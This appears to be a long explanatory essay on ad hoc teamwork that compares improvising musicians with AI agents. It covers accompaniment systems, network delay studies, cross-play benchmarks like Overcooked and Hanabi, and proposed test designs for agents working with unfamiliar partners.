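Free improvisers can coordinate without a common plan, and often without a common picture of the situation, but they do need roughly compatible goals. AI researchers often assume that a team needs a common goal, plan and picture of the situation. Saint-Germier and Canonne illustrate the need for compatible goals with rowers. A strong rower may prefer a slightly faster pace than a weak one, but both would much rather row in time than have half the boat rowing at random. They can coordinate because their disagreement about the value of any one outcome is small compared with the differences in value between outcomes. If that disagreement were large, it would make little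 sense to say that they were coordinating.

An agent that meets a stranger doesn't know whether they share a goal. Most research on ad hoc teamwork assumes they do, but Taylor-Davies and colleagues dropped that assumption. In their version of a fruit-gathering game, one agent might want apples and its partner oranges, and some fruit takes two agents to collect. A goal is worth pursuing if the agent would be rewarded for it and either the partner shares it or the agent can achieve it alone. The agent sees a noisy signal of what its partner wants.

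With their method, GRILL, the agent first learns how to reach each kind of goal by imitating recorded games. It then learns by trial and error which goal to choose, given its own goals and its partner's. The researchers compared GRILL with three methods that learned everything together, using the fruit game and a simpler game about reaching squares on a grid.

GRILL scored higher than the other methods in both games. In the fruit game it pursued worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, while the other methods often went after fruit that earned them nothing or that they could not collect. But when its partner shared GRILL's goals, GRILL worked alone too often, slightly more than the other methods did.

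The researchers also trained a version that learned to predict its partner's next action. This raised scores in the fruit game by only 5.5% when the agent had a clear signal of its partner's goals, but by 95% when the signal was very noisy and 143% when there was no signal. An agent can therefore infer a partner's goals from its actions, which helps most when it hasn't been told them. These were two-agent games on a small, fully visible grid, so the numbers won't carry over to a household or an office.

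A shared goal isn't enough either. In Maini and colleagues' number game, the language models all had the goal of hitting a group target, but they had no leader and no way to settle which of them should change their numbers and which should keep them. The models kept changing their numbers, whereas about four in ten of the Paris improvisers were silent at any moment.

Schober and Spiro asked their musicians afterwards what they thought had happened. None of these AI studies asked the agents the same question and compared their answers with how well the team did. The "ME" and "WE" prompts would also be easy to give to a group of language models.

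### How sure an agent needs to be

In the grid game, a corner square is worth 1 point if both agents want it and both go there. The centre square is worth 0.2 points, which an agent can get alone. Once an agent has reached one of these squares, it can't move again. If the probability that the partner will come to the corner is p, going there is worth p points on average, so the agent should go if p is above 0.2, even if the partner probably won't come.

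Now suppose that a failed attempt costs L points as well. The corner is worth p − (1 − p)L, and the agent should go only if

p > (0.2 + L) / (1 + L).

| Cost of a failed attempt | How sure the agent needs to be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 100 | 99% |

Music is close to the top row. When the saxophonist didn't come in, the pianist carried on alone, and the saxophonist liked the result. Players may even want their harmonies to clash, and Pras and colleagues speculate that music might be dull if the players understood everything the same way.

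The example of two robots carrying a heavy table belongs near the bottom row. If one lets go to open a door and the other can't hold the table alone, the table could fall. The robot should ask before letting go, since asking takes only a second.

Musicians also hear a misunderstanding almost at once, but in other kinds of teamwork a mistaken assumption can stay hidden. Suppose two agents manage a patient's medicines, and each assumes the other has checked for allergies. Both believe the check is done, so neither does it, and nothing looks wrong until the patient takes the drug. Copies of one language model may be especially prone to this, since they tend to make the same guesses. The agents need to explicitly confirm the few facts that an irreversible step depends on, and to check them against the patient's record instead of against each other. They can safely disagree about most other things,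 including which of them is leading.

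## Machines as unrehearsed musical partners

A musician who plays with a machine is both playing in a band and cooperating with an AI agent. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1980s, and *A Design Space for Live Music Agents* (Kim, Brade and colleagues, 2026) reviews 184 systems that play or respond to music in real time.

Some of these systems follow a written score, working out which note the player has reached and playing the other part. Others improvise. The trombonist and composer George Lewis built one of the best known, Voyager, in 1987. In *And the Computer Plays Along*, published in Communications of the ACM, he says he can try to influence its decisions but can't tell it what to do. Lewis based Voyager's rules on his own music. According to the composer Tod Machover, its responses suited players who knew Lewis's style, but not always players whose music was very different.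 Agents trained by self-play have a similar problem with unfamiliar partners.

A score follower is given its notes and only has to work out when to play them, while an improvising system also has to choose the notes.

### Following a pianist through a score

The ACCompanion, which Cancino-Chacón, Peter and colleagues (2023), in *The ACCompanion*, describe, plays one part of a piano piece while a person plays the other. It needs an instrument that reports the pitch, time and force of every note, such as a digital piano. It then works in a loop:

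1. It collects the notes the pianist plays in each 10-millisecond window and treats them as one chord.
2. It finds the pianist's place in the piece. The more reliable of its two methods compares the playing with earlier recordings of the same piece, ideally by the same pianist, which the researchers have already matched to the score.
3. It estimates the tempo by dividing the time between the last two onsets by the number of beats between them in the score. If two notes half a beat apart came 300 milliseconds apart, a beat lasts 600 milliseconds.
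4. It smooths this estimate, which would otherwise jump about, and predicts the next onset. A note due a quarter of a beat later should come after 150 milliseconds.
5. It plays its own notes at the predicted times, matching the pianist's loudness and how long the pianist holds each note.

The researchers tested several ways of doing the fourth step on recordings of difficult solo pieces by Chopin and Beethoven.

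| How the system updates the tempo | Average error in predicting the next onset |
|---|---|
| Uses the latest estimate as it is | 4,280 ms |
| Corrects part of each timing error | 82 ms |
| Corrects errors and anticipates, based on ADAM | 94 ms |
| Corrects errors and uses earlier recordings | 23 ms |

Error correction made by far the biggest difference. The version based on ADAM did slightly worse than correction alone, possibly because it anticipates by averaging recent beats. An average lags behind a pianist who is steadily slowing down, whereas the original ADAM extends the trend.

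The 23-millisecond figure in the last row is too optimistic. The researchers had only one recording of each piece, so they made the "earlier recordings" by adding random timing errors to the performance they were testing. These versions were more alike than a pianist's real performances of a piece would be. The recordings also couldn't respond to the accompaniment, so the test measured only how the accompaniment adapted to the pianist.

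When the ACCompanion calculated that the pianist playing with it was slowing down, it slowed down too. The pianist then slowed to match it, which made it slow down further. A human accompanist would try to keep the tempo stable. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues concluded that an accompaniment system also has to model this feedback loop and determine when to follow and when to lead.

Three of the researchers, two of them professionally trained pianists, wrote about playing with the system. One piece began with a chord and then a short wait, which made the system race ahead so fast that the pianist couldn't rejoin it. They solved this by cutting the chord. Another pianist never trusted the system to come in at the right tempo, and spent the piece pulling it along and testing how much change it could handle. All three had helped develop the system, so they knew its faults better than a stranger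 would. But the second pianist's complaint is about more than timing, since the performance was stressful even though it held together.

### Choosing the notes in advance

In *ReaLJam*, Scarlatos, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a system that improvises chords to go with a melody. It uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. They trained it on about 30,000 excerpts from pop songs, then used reinforcement learning to reward chords that suit the melody.

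The player sets a tempo and starts playing. The system plays nothing for the first eight beats because it needs some melody to work from. After that, the player's computer keeps sending everything played so far to a server. The server predicts how the melody will continue, chooses chords to fit that prediction and sends back enough for the next four beats. The chords fall down the player's screen towards a picture of a keyboard, and each one sounds when it gets there.

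Most replies arrive within 100 milliseconds, and a late reply doesn't cause a gap because the computer already has four beats of chords. But the model chose those chords to fit the melody it predicted. A setting called the commit time determines how long before sounding a chord becomes final. If it is four beats, each chord is final as soon as it appears, two seconds before it sounds at 120 beats a minute. If it is zero, chords can change until they sound, and the system often switched them abruptly.

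Six musicians experienced in improvising each tried the system for an hour, comparing short performances with different settings. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated their enjoyment at 4.3, but both their sense of control and how well the chords adapted to their melody at only 2.7. They disagreed about the commit time. One liked chords that came "just in time", while another felt that late changes interfered with their playing. Most found the music more interesting when they couldn't see the coming chords, yet five of the six chose to see them in their final performance. A visible plan seems to help as a pianist's nod does, though one player hardly looked at the screen.

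ReaLJam adapts its notes but not its timing. It calculates when to play each chord from the chosen tempo, so the chords don't slow down when the player does. Its correction gain is zero, like a metronome's. The ACCompanion adapts its timing to the pianist, but its notes are fixed. The musicians whom Becker and Faulkner described had to adapt both their notes and their timing.

### How late is too late

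Musicians begin to have trouble when each hears the other about 28 milliseconds late, according to earlier research cited in *Trade-offs in Coordination Strategies for Duet Jazz Performances Subject to Network Delay* (Cheston, Cross and Harrison, 2024). Sound takes about that long to travel ten metres. People in conversation can manage delays of up to about 500 milliseconds.

The phase correction model shows why such a short delay matters. Suppose two players start exactly together, but each hears the other 45 milliseconds late. To each, their own note seems 45 milliseconds early, so they correct half of the error by waiting an extra 22.5 milliseconds. They are still together, so the same thing happens on the next beat. A beat that should last 500 milliseconds lasts 522.5, and the tempo drops from 120 to about 115 beats a minute. If the players start to treat the slower beat as the right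 one, they will keep slowing down.

They can avoid this if one of them leads and ignores the other. The leader holds the tempo, and the follower plays along with what comes through the headphones. But the follower is then playing 45 milliseconds behind the leader, and the leader hears the follower 90 milliseconds late.

### Five jazz duos on a slow connection

Cheston and colleagues tested how professional musicians deal with this. They asked five duos, each a pianist and a drummer, to improvise on a blues in B flat at 120 beats a minute. The players heard each other through headphones and saw each other only on screens, and a computer delayed what each player received by 0, 23, 45, 90 or 180 milliseconds. The longest delay was close to what the researchers had measured on a Zoom call. In some takes the delay also varied, as it does on a real network. The researchers told the players only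 that what they heard from their partner would change during the experiment.

With no delay, the average asynchrony was 33 milliseconds. At a delay of 23 milliseconds, the musicians in three of the five duos rated their performances lower, although the researchers found no change in their timing. At 45 milliseconds, the musicians in all five duos gave lower ratings. Eighty-eight listeners recruited online were a little more tolerant, giving lower ratings to two duos at 45 milliseconds and to all five at 90. Variation in the delay mattered much less than its length, partly because players who ended up on different beats could add or drop one.

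The duos handled the delay in two ways. In three of them, the pianist adjusted to the drummer much more than the drummer adjusted to the pianist. They hadn't discussed this, but keeping time is the drummer's job in jazz, so this is another case where a player's part helps determine who leads. In the other two duos, both players adjusted by similar amounts.

The researchers then simulated 90-second performances using gains based on the real ones. With a delay, mutual adjustment kept the players closest together but made them slow down. A leader kept the tempo steadier but left the players further apart. If neither player adjusted, they were several seconds apart by the end. Without a delay, leading and mutual adjustment worked about equally well, so players can't learn from an ordinary rehearsal which they will need on a slow connection.

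The better choice also depends on what the players want. The drummer in one of the mutually adjusting duos thought that cohesion probably mattered more than an accurate tempo and that the two players sounded better when they slowed down to meet each other.

The results at 180 milliseconds don't fit the simple model. No duo slowed down significantly, and the players were often more positive about these takes than about those with shorter delays. Cheston and colleagues suggest that players may have stopped listening to each other, or may have heard a very late partner as early for the next beat and sped up to catch up.

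Only one duo had never played together. Its members adjusted to each other about equally, and after one take each thought the other had been adapting. The members of the other mutually adjusting duo already knew each other, and one of them called it "a battle of wills", so mutual adjustment may not come from being strangers with unsettled roles. One pair of strangers is too few to show whether unfamiliarity makes a delay harder to deal with.

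### How fast current systems respond

A system can produce music fast enough to play without gaps and still respond slowly. *Live Music Models* (Lyria Team, 2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore defines a live music model as one that generates sound in a continuous stream, at least as fast as the sound plays, and responds to the user with little delay. The team's own model, Magenta RealTime, generated music in two-second chunks, so users heard the effect of changing their instructions after about three seconds.

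Magenta, Google's music research team, released a second version in June 2026 that generates 40 milliseconds of audio at a time, runs on a laptop and responds in about 200 milliseconds. That delay is still too long for a person to control individual drum hits. The new version also can't yet take live audio from another musician, a feature the team says would make jamming possible.

In *Real-Time Language Model Jamming*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how long their accompaniment system, StreamMUSE, took to answer a request. *LiveBand* (2026) reports how long a model that generates accompaniment as audio takes to compute each tenth of a second of sound.

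| System | Typical time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Magenta RealTime | about 3,000 ms | from the user's change to the sound |
| Magenta RealTime 2 | about 200 ms | from the user's change to the sound |
| StreamMUSE, server in the same building | 100 ms or more | request and reply |
| StreamMUSE, server elsewhere | 150 ms or more | request and reply |
| ReaLJam | mostly under 100 ms | request and reply |
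| LiveBand | about 84 ms | computing one step of audio |

The times cover different things, so they don't give a fair ranking. All of them are well above 28 milliseconds, but that limit applies to sound that reaches the other player late. A machine that takes 200 milliseconds to respond can still play on the beat if it chooses its notes 200 milliseconds early. People do the same when they predict a partner's next note. Engineers have long used this approach to control machinery with known delays, according to *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment* (2025). A slow response mainly limits the machine's ability to deal with surprises.

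StreamMUSE divides each beat into four ticks, which last 125 milliseconds at 120 beats a minute. If a reply takes 200 milliseconds, which rounds up to two ticks, the system shouldn't send requests more often than every two ticks, or they will pile up. Each reply has to cover at least four ticks, two until the next request and two until the answer to it arrives. At 180 beats a minute a tick lasts only 83 milliseconds, so a 200-millisecond reply takes three ticks and has to cover six. Longer replies also take longer to compute, so at fast tempos there may be no combination of request interval and reply length that works.

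Zheng and colleagues tested this with 64 recorded melodies. One group of settings had accompaniment ready 99.5% of the time when the model ran on the player's computer, but only 38% of the time when it ran on another computer in the same building. Requesting notes half as often and asking for more of them raised this to 95%. An agent may therefore need to measure its own delay before it can choose how to work with a partner. Even with the best live settings, the model's music was much less like real accompaniment than when it wasn't playing live.

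Musicians who tried the systems in *Live Music Diffusion Models* (2026) consistently said that a shorter delay would allow more flexible interaction. The system in *LiveBand* has a short delay, but its sound quality is weaker than its fit with the rest of the music. Listeners rated its sound quality 2.6, compared with 3.9 for real accompaniment, and its fit 3.4, compared with 4.1.

### Believing the partner is a machine

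People may play differently just because they think their partner is a machine. Thelle and Fiebrink, in *How do Musicians Experience Jamming with a Co-Creative “AI”?*, separated this belief from the quality of the machine by using a human pianist as the "AI". Three experienced improvisers each played for 15 minutes with the pianist, who was in another room, and none of them suspected that their partner was human. They had buttons for asking the "AI" to change or go back to what it was doing before.

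All three musicians paid less attention than usual to musical conventions because they assumed the program didn't follow any. Two of them felt freer because they thought nobody was judging them, and they were also less critical of what they heard. One said she had tried many things she would never have done with people, and was visibly upset to learn that she had been playing with a person.

Three people are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers relied on interviews instead of comparing the music. Nobody played with the same pianist while knowing he was human. Still, all three described a change in the same direction, and the pianist's playing can't explain it, because he was a professional musician.

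In *If Turing played piano with an artificial partner*, Dotov, Camarena and colleagues (2024), by contrast, told people who or what they were playing with. Twenty people with some piano experience took eight-second turns with another person and with a neural network. None of the human pairs had played together before, and most had never met. The researchers set up the network in eight ways, varying how long its phrases were, how freely it improvised and how closely it imitated the player.

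People enjoyed playing with a person more than with any version of the network, by 0.9 to 1.9 points on a seven-point scale. Imitation made the biggest difference to how connected they felt to their partner. On a scale from 0 to 6, human partners scored 3.5. The short-phrase network scored 3.1 and 3.2 when it imitated closely, and under 1 when it didn't. A version with much longer phrases had impressed listeners in earlier research, but the researchers dropped it after a trial run because it interrupted the exchange.

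This suggests that a simple partner that responds to you can be more enjoyable to play with than a sophisticated one that doesn't. The network didn't even have a memory of earlier turns. But everyone knew when they were playing with a machine, so the lower enjoyment could come from the network's playing, from knowing it was a machine, or both.

### How much rehearsal these partners needed

Many of these machines aren't really unrehearsed partners. The ACCompanion works best with recordings from the pianist's own rehearsals, and its developers adjusted its settings to suit the performer for public concerts. Thelle and Fiebrink's hidden pianist met the researcher several times and rehearsed four ways of responding, from shadowing the player closely to trying to change what the player did.

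*Agents in Concert* (Brade, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer preparation. Researchers at MIT worked with leading local jazz musicians for two months before a concert for 97 people, where the musicians improvised three pieces with AI systems. The researchers fitted each piece to the players' strengths and the system's limitations. One system showed the musicians a forecast of what it was about to play, as ReaLJam does. The musicians tended to restrain the systems' wilder behaviour, while some of the audience had hoped to see more of it. Afterwards the musicians said they wanted more practice so that they could give the systems more freedom.

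According to Zheng and colleagues, one of those systems, the jam_bot, also depends on hand-written rules and training on a particular artist's music. That makes it more like a new band member than a stranger sitting in for the night.

The ACCompanion's public demonstrations come closer to ad hoc teamwork. Audience members played simple melodies without preparation while the system played the rest. This resembles a good accompanist helping a beginner, but the researchers didn't measure how well it went.

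### Late information and expectations outside music

Delay causes a second problem for agents that correct a shared error, even if they know exactly how late their information is. Suppose two agents can see the error between them only one step late. If they correct a total fraction s of it, the next error is the current error minus s times the previous one. Here is what happens to an error of 40 that appears at step 0:

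| Step | Immediate information, s = 1 | One step late, s = 1 | One step late, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −40 | −10 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 6 | 0 | 40 | −5 |

When the agents' information is one step old, correcting the whole error makes it oscillate forever, so their total correction has to stay below 1, compared with 2 when information is immediate. The best total is a little under 0.5, and even then the variance is about 2.4 times what the agents could achieve with immediate information. In Maini and colleagues' number game, the language models' average correction was large enough that errors would grow if feedback came one round late.

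This applies to any agent that thinks for a while before it acts. A robot that takes three seconds to plan is responding to where its partner was three seconds ago. It can predict where the partner will be, make smaller corrections, or keep to a plan that the partner can see. ReaLJam predicts and keeps to a visible plan. Prediction and smaller corrections can conflict, because an agent that trusts bad predictions will make large corrections to errors that don't exist.

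Engineers have tested prediction and visible plans on musical machines, but none of the studies above varies an agent's delay while it works with an unfamiliar partner on a non-musical task. None of the studies of musical machines varies both what people believe about their partner and what the partner really is. Varying both matters because belief could push results either way. Someone who expects a robot to be clumsy may give it extra room and make it look better than it is, while someone who expects it to be clever may stop checking its work.

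## How to test an agent with unfamiliar partners

In 2010 Stone and colleagues proposed a way to decide which of two agents works better with strangers. It resembles a band trying out two substitutes for a missing player:

1. Collect a pool of possible teammates and a set of tasks.
2. Draw a task at random, then draw a team whose expected score on such tasks reaches a minimum that the testers have set.
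3. Remove one member of the team at random.
4. Put one candidate in the empty place and record the team's score. Then do the same with the other candidate.
5. Repeat this with new tasks and teams, and add up the scores. The candidate with the higher total is the better teammate.

The minimum score excludes teams so weak that they would fail with any substitute. Both candidates get the same task and the same teammates, so an easy draw helps them equally. The candidates may know the pool of teammates in advance, but not which ones they will meet in a given round.

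Which candidate wins depends on the mix of teammates in the pool. Suppose nine in ten teammates are patient and one is stubborn. One candidate scores 10 with patient teammates and 0 with stubborn ones, for an average of 9. The other scores 8 with everybody and loses, although it is the only one that can work with both kinds. Testers should therefore report the score for each kind of teammate as well as the average. They can also test the team with the original member whom the candidates replace, which shows how much the team loses by taking on a stranger.

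### Reading a cross-play matrix

Researchers who don't have a pool of teammates often make one by training the same kind of agent several times. Suppose they train agents A, B and C separately, and each learns both to cook and to serve. The researchers then try every combination:

| | A serves | B serves | C serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooks | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| B cooks | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| C cooks | 3 | 3 | 10 |

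The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which are all 10. The other six cells hold the cross-play scores, which average 3. A designer who tested only self-play would think all three agents were excellent. Researchers report the two averages separately because the average of all nine cells, 5.3, describes neither situation.

Each pair appears twice, with the jobs swapped, because an agent may be better at one job than the other. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes tests of language-model agents in both positions in Overcooked. Their scores varied widely with the partner and the kitchen.

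A cross-play average can also hide a pattern. If A and B scored 9 together and both scored 0 with C, the average would still be 3. A and B would probably share a convention that C lacks, whereas in the table above no two different agents work well together. Researchers need to look at the individual cells to tell these cases apart.

High cross-play scores are not enough either, because agents trained by the same method may share habits that nobody else has. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested Hanabi agents whose training encouraged them to keep trying varied moves. These agents averaged 24.43 points out of 25 with separately trained agents of the same kind, but 4.41 with a bot that follows human players' conventions.

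An agent may score poorly in a pair for reasons other than its partner. In the maze experiments, Davidson and colleagues gave a single agent both halves of the map before testing it in a pair. About a third of the models did significantly worse than with one complete map, so combining the halves was part of their difficulty. Without this control, the researchers might have attributed all of the difficulty to the partner.

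Researchers also need to separate coordination from general ability. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) compares six mixed teams of three language models with teams of copies of each model. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but most scored higher on the basic tasks. A single combined score could have made mixing the models look like a simple improvement. Most of the teams played only ten times, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

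### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

A new partner can also lead an agent into situations it has never seen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, and pressing it lights the odd-numbered one for one animal and the even-numbered one for the other. Bob can always work out the animal from whether the lit bulb's number is odd or even, so the players don't need a convention.

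Agents trained by self-play failed with new partners because each had learned to read only the bulbs its own partner used. An agent trained with a partner that pressed buttons at random performed perfectly with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues suspected that the original Overcooked had the same flaw. They trained ten agents by ordinary self-play, in which an agent practises only with copies of itself. They trained ten more the same way, but started their practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together.

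| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The researchers conclude that the old kitchens mostly tested whether agents could handle unfamiliar situations. The evidence is very good for Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play almost disappeared. It is weaker for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remained, so conflicting habits may matter there too. The method is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it, because the starting situations came from games between the agents that the researchers later paired, and nobody can collect such games with a partner they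 haven't met.

Their new version, OvercookedV2, makes coordination necessary by hiding the recipe from one of the cooks. It has three kinds of kitchen:

- In the "grounded" kitchens, the cook who knows the recipe can pay to show it to the partner. This is a longer version of the Cat & Dog game.
- In the "test-time" kitchens, nobody can show the recipe, but both cooks learn whether a delivered dish was right. They can use this to work out a code as they play.
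- In the "demo" kitchens, the cook who knows the recipe can reveal it only by starting to cook it.

All four methods Gessler and colleagues tried did badly with unfamiliar partners. In one test-time kitchen, agents trained by self-play scored 145 with themselves and −81 with others, because agents lose points for wrong dishes. The researchers thought kitchens like this would need fundamentally new methods.

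By November 2026, general-purpose language models had largely solved them. Chirra and colleagues gave each model ordinary programming tools and a description of the game, and asked it to write a program that would play well with partners written independently. The model had up to two hours to test the program against copies of itself and improve it. The finished program then played without the model's help. Each model did this six times, with no access to its other attempts, and the researchers paired the resulting programs.

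| Kitchen | Best method in 2025 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo, simple | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo, wide | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | 23 | 177 | 218 |

These are cross-play scores, and most are close to the same programs' self-play scores. Programs written by different models also worked well together. By contrast, Hayler and colleagues found that language models struggled in much simpler games. They used older models, which had to write each program in one attempt.

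The models might have read about these kitchens during training, so Chirra and colleagues tested whether they could name them. The two Claude models could name all six and GPT-6 Astra could name none, but Astra's programs still beat every earlier method. Programs from separate attempts also worked together in two new kitchens the researchers designed. Memory may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain most of the result.

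OvercookedV2 still tests only part of ad hoc teamwork. Chirra and colleagues told every program's author to prepare for strangers, but real partners may not have prepared at all. The in-context adaptation benchmark partly addresses this by pairing agents with clumsy partners in the same game, though neither test includes people.

### Stand-ins for human players

Testing with people is slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built artificial stand-ins for human Hanabi players. They first trained neural networks to predict players' moves in more than 147,000 games from an online community whose members share conventions for giving and reading hints. These networks were brittle, because one unusual move could put them in a position they hadn't seen in the data. In three-player games with copies of themselves, they lost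 all their lives, and so scored zero, about 70% of the time.

The researchers then trained the networks further through play with copies of themselves, with a penalty for moving away from human play. Scores of zero almost disappeared. The new versions were slightly worse at predicting human moves, but in two-player games their first choice still matched the human's 63% of the time. They also gave hints about as often as people did.

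Researchers have to register their experiment in advance and then get one test run of 1,000 games. The stand-ins run on the organisers' computers, so nobody can train against them. Only 3,079 of the human games are public.

On the first leaderboard, the best two-player agent averaged 21.04, compared with 22.76 when the stand-ins played each other. Its designers used off-belief learning, in which every agent interprets its partner's moves according to the same reference strategy. The language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 9.91 when the researchers described the human conventions to it, and scored zero in at least half of its games.

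Chirra and colleagues tested newer agents with the same stand-ins and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program from the Hanabi community that follows a basic set of the human conventions.

| Agent | With separately made agents of its kind | With stand-ins trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
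| Claude Fable 5.1, rules and conventions | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Neural network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The network in the last row learned by self-play and was rewarded for matching the moves of a program Astra had written from the conventions. It did best with both kinds of partner. Its 21.75 isn't directly comparable with the 21.04 on the first leaderboard, because Chirra and colleagues measured 19.70 for off-belief learning and also got a higher score when the stand-ins played each other.

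Off-belief learning and Fable do equally well with the stand-ins when Fable isn't told the conventions, but with the bot, Fable scores almost ten points more than off-belief learning. The stand-ins and the bot are both supposed to play like people, so the choice of partner can determine whether two agents look equal or very different. Describing the conventions to Fable helped a lot with the bot but not with the stand-ins, perhaps because the stand-ins learned from people who mix simple and advanced conventions.

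The stand-ins appear to resemble human players, but Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the final check would be to have them play with real people. They also imitate good players. The public two-player games average 23.4 points, with a low of 13, so the challenge shows little about working with a beginner. Like other frozen partners, the stand-ins don't learn from one game to the next.

The closest comparison with people in these results comes from Yokai, another cooperative card game. In one version, programs written by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.9 and 6.5 when paired with separately written programs, while pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games. The programs played well with each other, but a program and a person might still do badly together.

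### Seven designs from the music laboratory

These benchmarks mainly vary who the partner is. Experiments with musicians also vary what the partner can hear, what they know and how long the two have played together.

**Swapping partners.** Ragert and colleagues put each pianist in two duos, and Jacoby and colleagues had drummers exchange parts after every take. Testers of AI agents can likewise vary the partner and the role, and measure how much the score depends on each. Suppose agent A scores 8 with one partner and 6 with another, while agent B scores 5 and 7. A test with only the first partner would make A look much better, while a test with only the second would make B look slightly better. Swapping partners also exposes conventions that work only with particular partners. AI researchers routinely run such tests between agents, which they call cross-play, but seldom with people.

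**Comparing a live partner with a recording.** Setzler and Goldstone had musicians play both live duets and "ghost" duets with a recording in one session, and varied the order between pairs so that tiredness or practice wouldn't favour either kind. An AI version would have three conditions: a replay of the partner's old moves, a frozen partner that reacts but doesn't learn, and a partner that learns. If the team scores 40, 55 and 60, the partner's reactions add 15 points and its learning adds another 5. An agent that leaves all the adjusting to its partner would score much worse with the replay than with a partner that reacts. Most AI benchmarks include only the frozen partner. Replays suit short tasks, because the recorded moves eventually stop fitting the situation, as when the partner tries to pick up a plate that isn't there.

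**Introducing a disturbance.** Researchers have changed the tempo during tapping experiments and disturbed string quartets in the middle of a performance. In a kitchen, testers could change the recipe without warning and count the meals lost before output recovers. If a kitchen that normally makes ten meals an hour makes four, then seven, then nine, and then ten again, it has lost ten meals. A kitchen that drops only to eight but stays there for ten hours has lost twenty. This test exposes agents that follow a memorised routine and those that over-correct. AI researchers occasionally run tests of this kind. Tisnikar and colleagues changed what a simulated partner could do during a series of household tasks, and their agent updated its estimates.

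**Repeating encounters.** Testers can have an agent repeat a task with the same partner, as Ragert and colleagues' pianists did, and compare the first attempt with the later ones. This reveals agents that start well but never improve. A rising score doesn't show whether the agent has learned the task or the partner, but testers can find out by changing the partner again. Suppose a team's score rises from 40 to 70 over ten games, and the agent then scores 60 in its first game with somebody new. About 20 points of the improvement came from learning the task and 10 from learning the partner. The in-context adaptation benchmark already repeats games with the same partner, but its agents learned too little for this comparison.

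**Giving one agent a secret role.** Chang and colleagues secretly made one member of a string quartet the leader. Testers could privately tell one agent in a team which goal matters most, then measure how soon the others' choices start to depend on that agent's. This would expose an agent that always takes charge, or one that follows whoever talks most. None of the benchmarks above does this. Davidson and colleagues changed which model spoke first, but both models could see which one it was.

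**Collecting ratings.** Setzler and Goldstone collected ratings from both the pianists and listeners who didn't know which duets were live. Partners can report effort that the result doesn't show, such as when a person quietly fixes everything an agent does. Outside judges can check whether the partners' opinions come from what happened or from what they believed about the agent. AI researchers often collect user ratings, but none of the benchmarks above adds judges who don't know which condition they are rating.

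Testers could compare real pairs with scrambled ones, made by combining an agent's log with that of a partner from another session. Goupil and colleagues did this with trios of improvisers. Two cooks may both go to the stove after five minutes because the soup is ready. If real pairs move together 30% of the time and scrambled pairs 25%, most of the apparent coordination comes from the recipe. None of the benchmarks above makes this comparison.

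### A coding agent joins two programmers

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new coding agent is better than its old one at joining two unfamiliar programmers. Following Stone and colleagues, the testers recruit teams of three programmers who can already do this kind of work together and remove one member at random. The remaining pair works with the old agent one day and the new agent another day, without knowing which is which. Half the pairs start with the old agent, and every pair switches to a different program on the second day.

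The testers divide the information so that everyone is needed. One programmer has the customer's requests, the other knows the rules for the database, and only the agent has read all the code. There are four jobs each day.

| Job | What the testers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduce the agent to the pair | Time to finish with strangers |
| 2 | Give the same team a similar job | Improvement since the first job |
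| 3 | Halfway through, tell one programmer that the date format has changed | Extra time until all the code uses the new format |
| 4 | Privately put one programmer in charge of priorities | How soon the agent follows that person when the two disagree |

The testers can give some additional pairs an agent that sees the task but not the programmers' messages or edits. If these teams finish as quickly as the others, the people are probably doing all the adjusting. A recording of the agent would be useless for this test because it couldn't answer questions.

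After the fourth job, the agent keeps its notes and joins a different pair for a job on the same program. This separates what it has learned about the program from what it has learned about the people. The testers also time each agent working alone with all the information.

Both programmers rate each job and report how much of the agent's work they had to redo. Experienced outside programmers then read the messages and finished code, with names removed, and rate how well the team worked together. Finally, the testers count how often the agent opens a file soon after a programmer changes it. They compare this with the count they get when they match the agent's log to a different pair's log for the same job.

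The results might look like this, in minutes:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with all the information | 40 | 25 |
| First job with strangers | 45 | 50 |
| Second job with the same pair | 44 | 35 |
| First job with a new pair, same program | 44 | 48 |
| Extra time after the date format changed | 6 | 15 |

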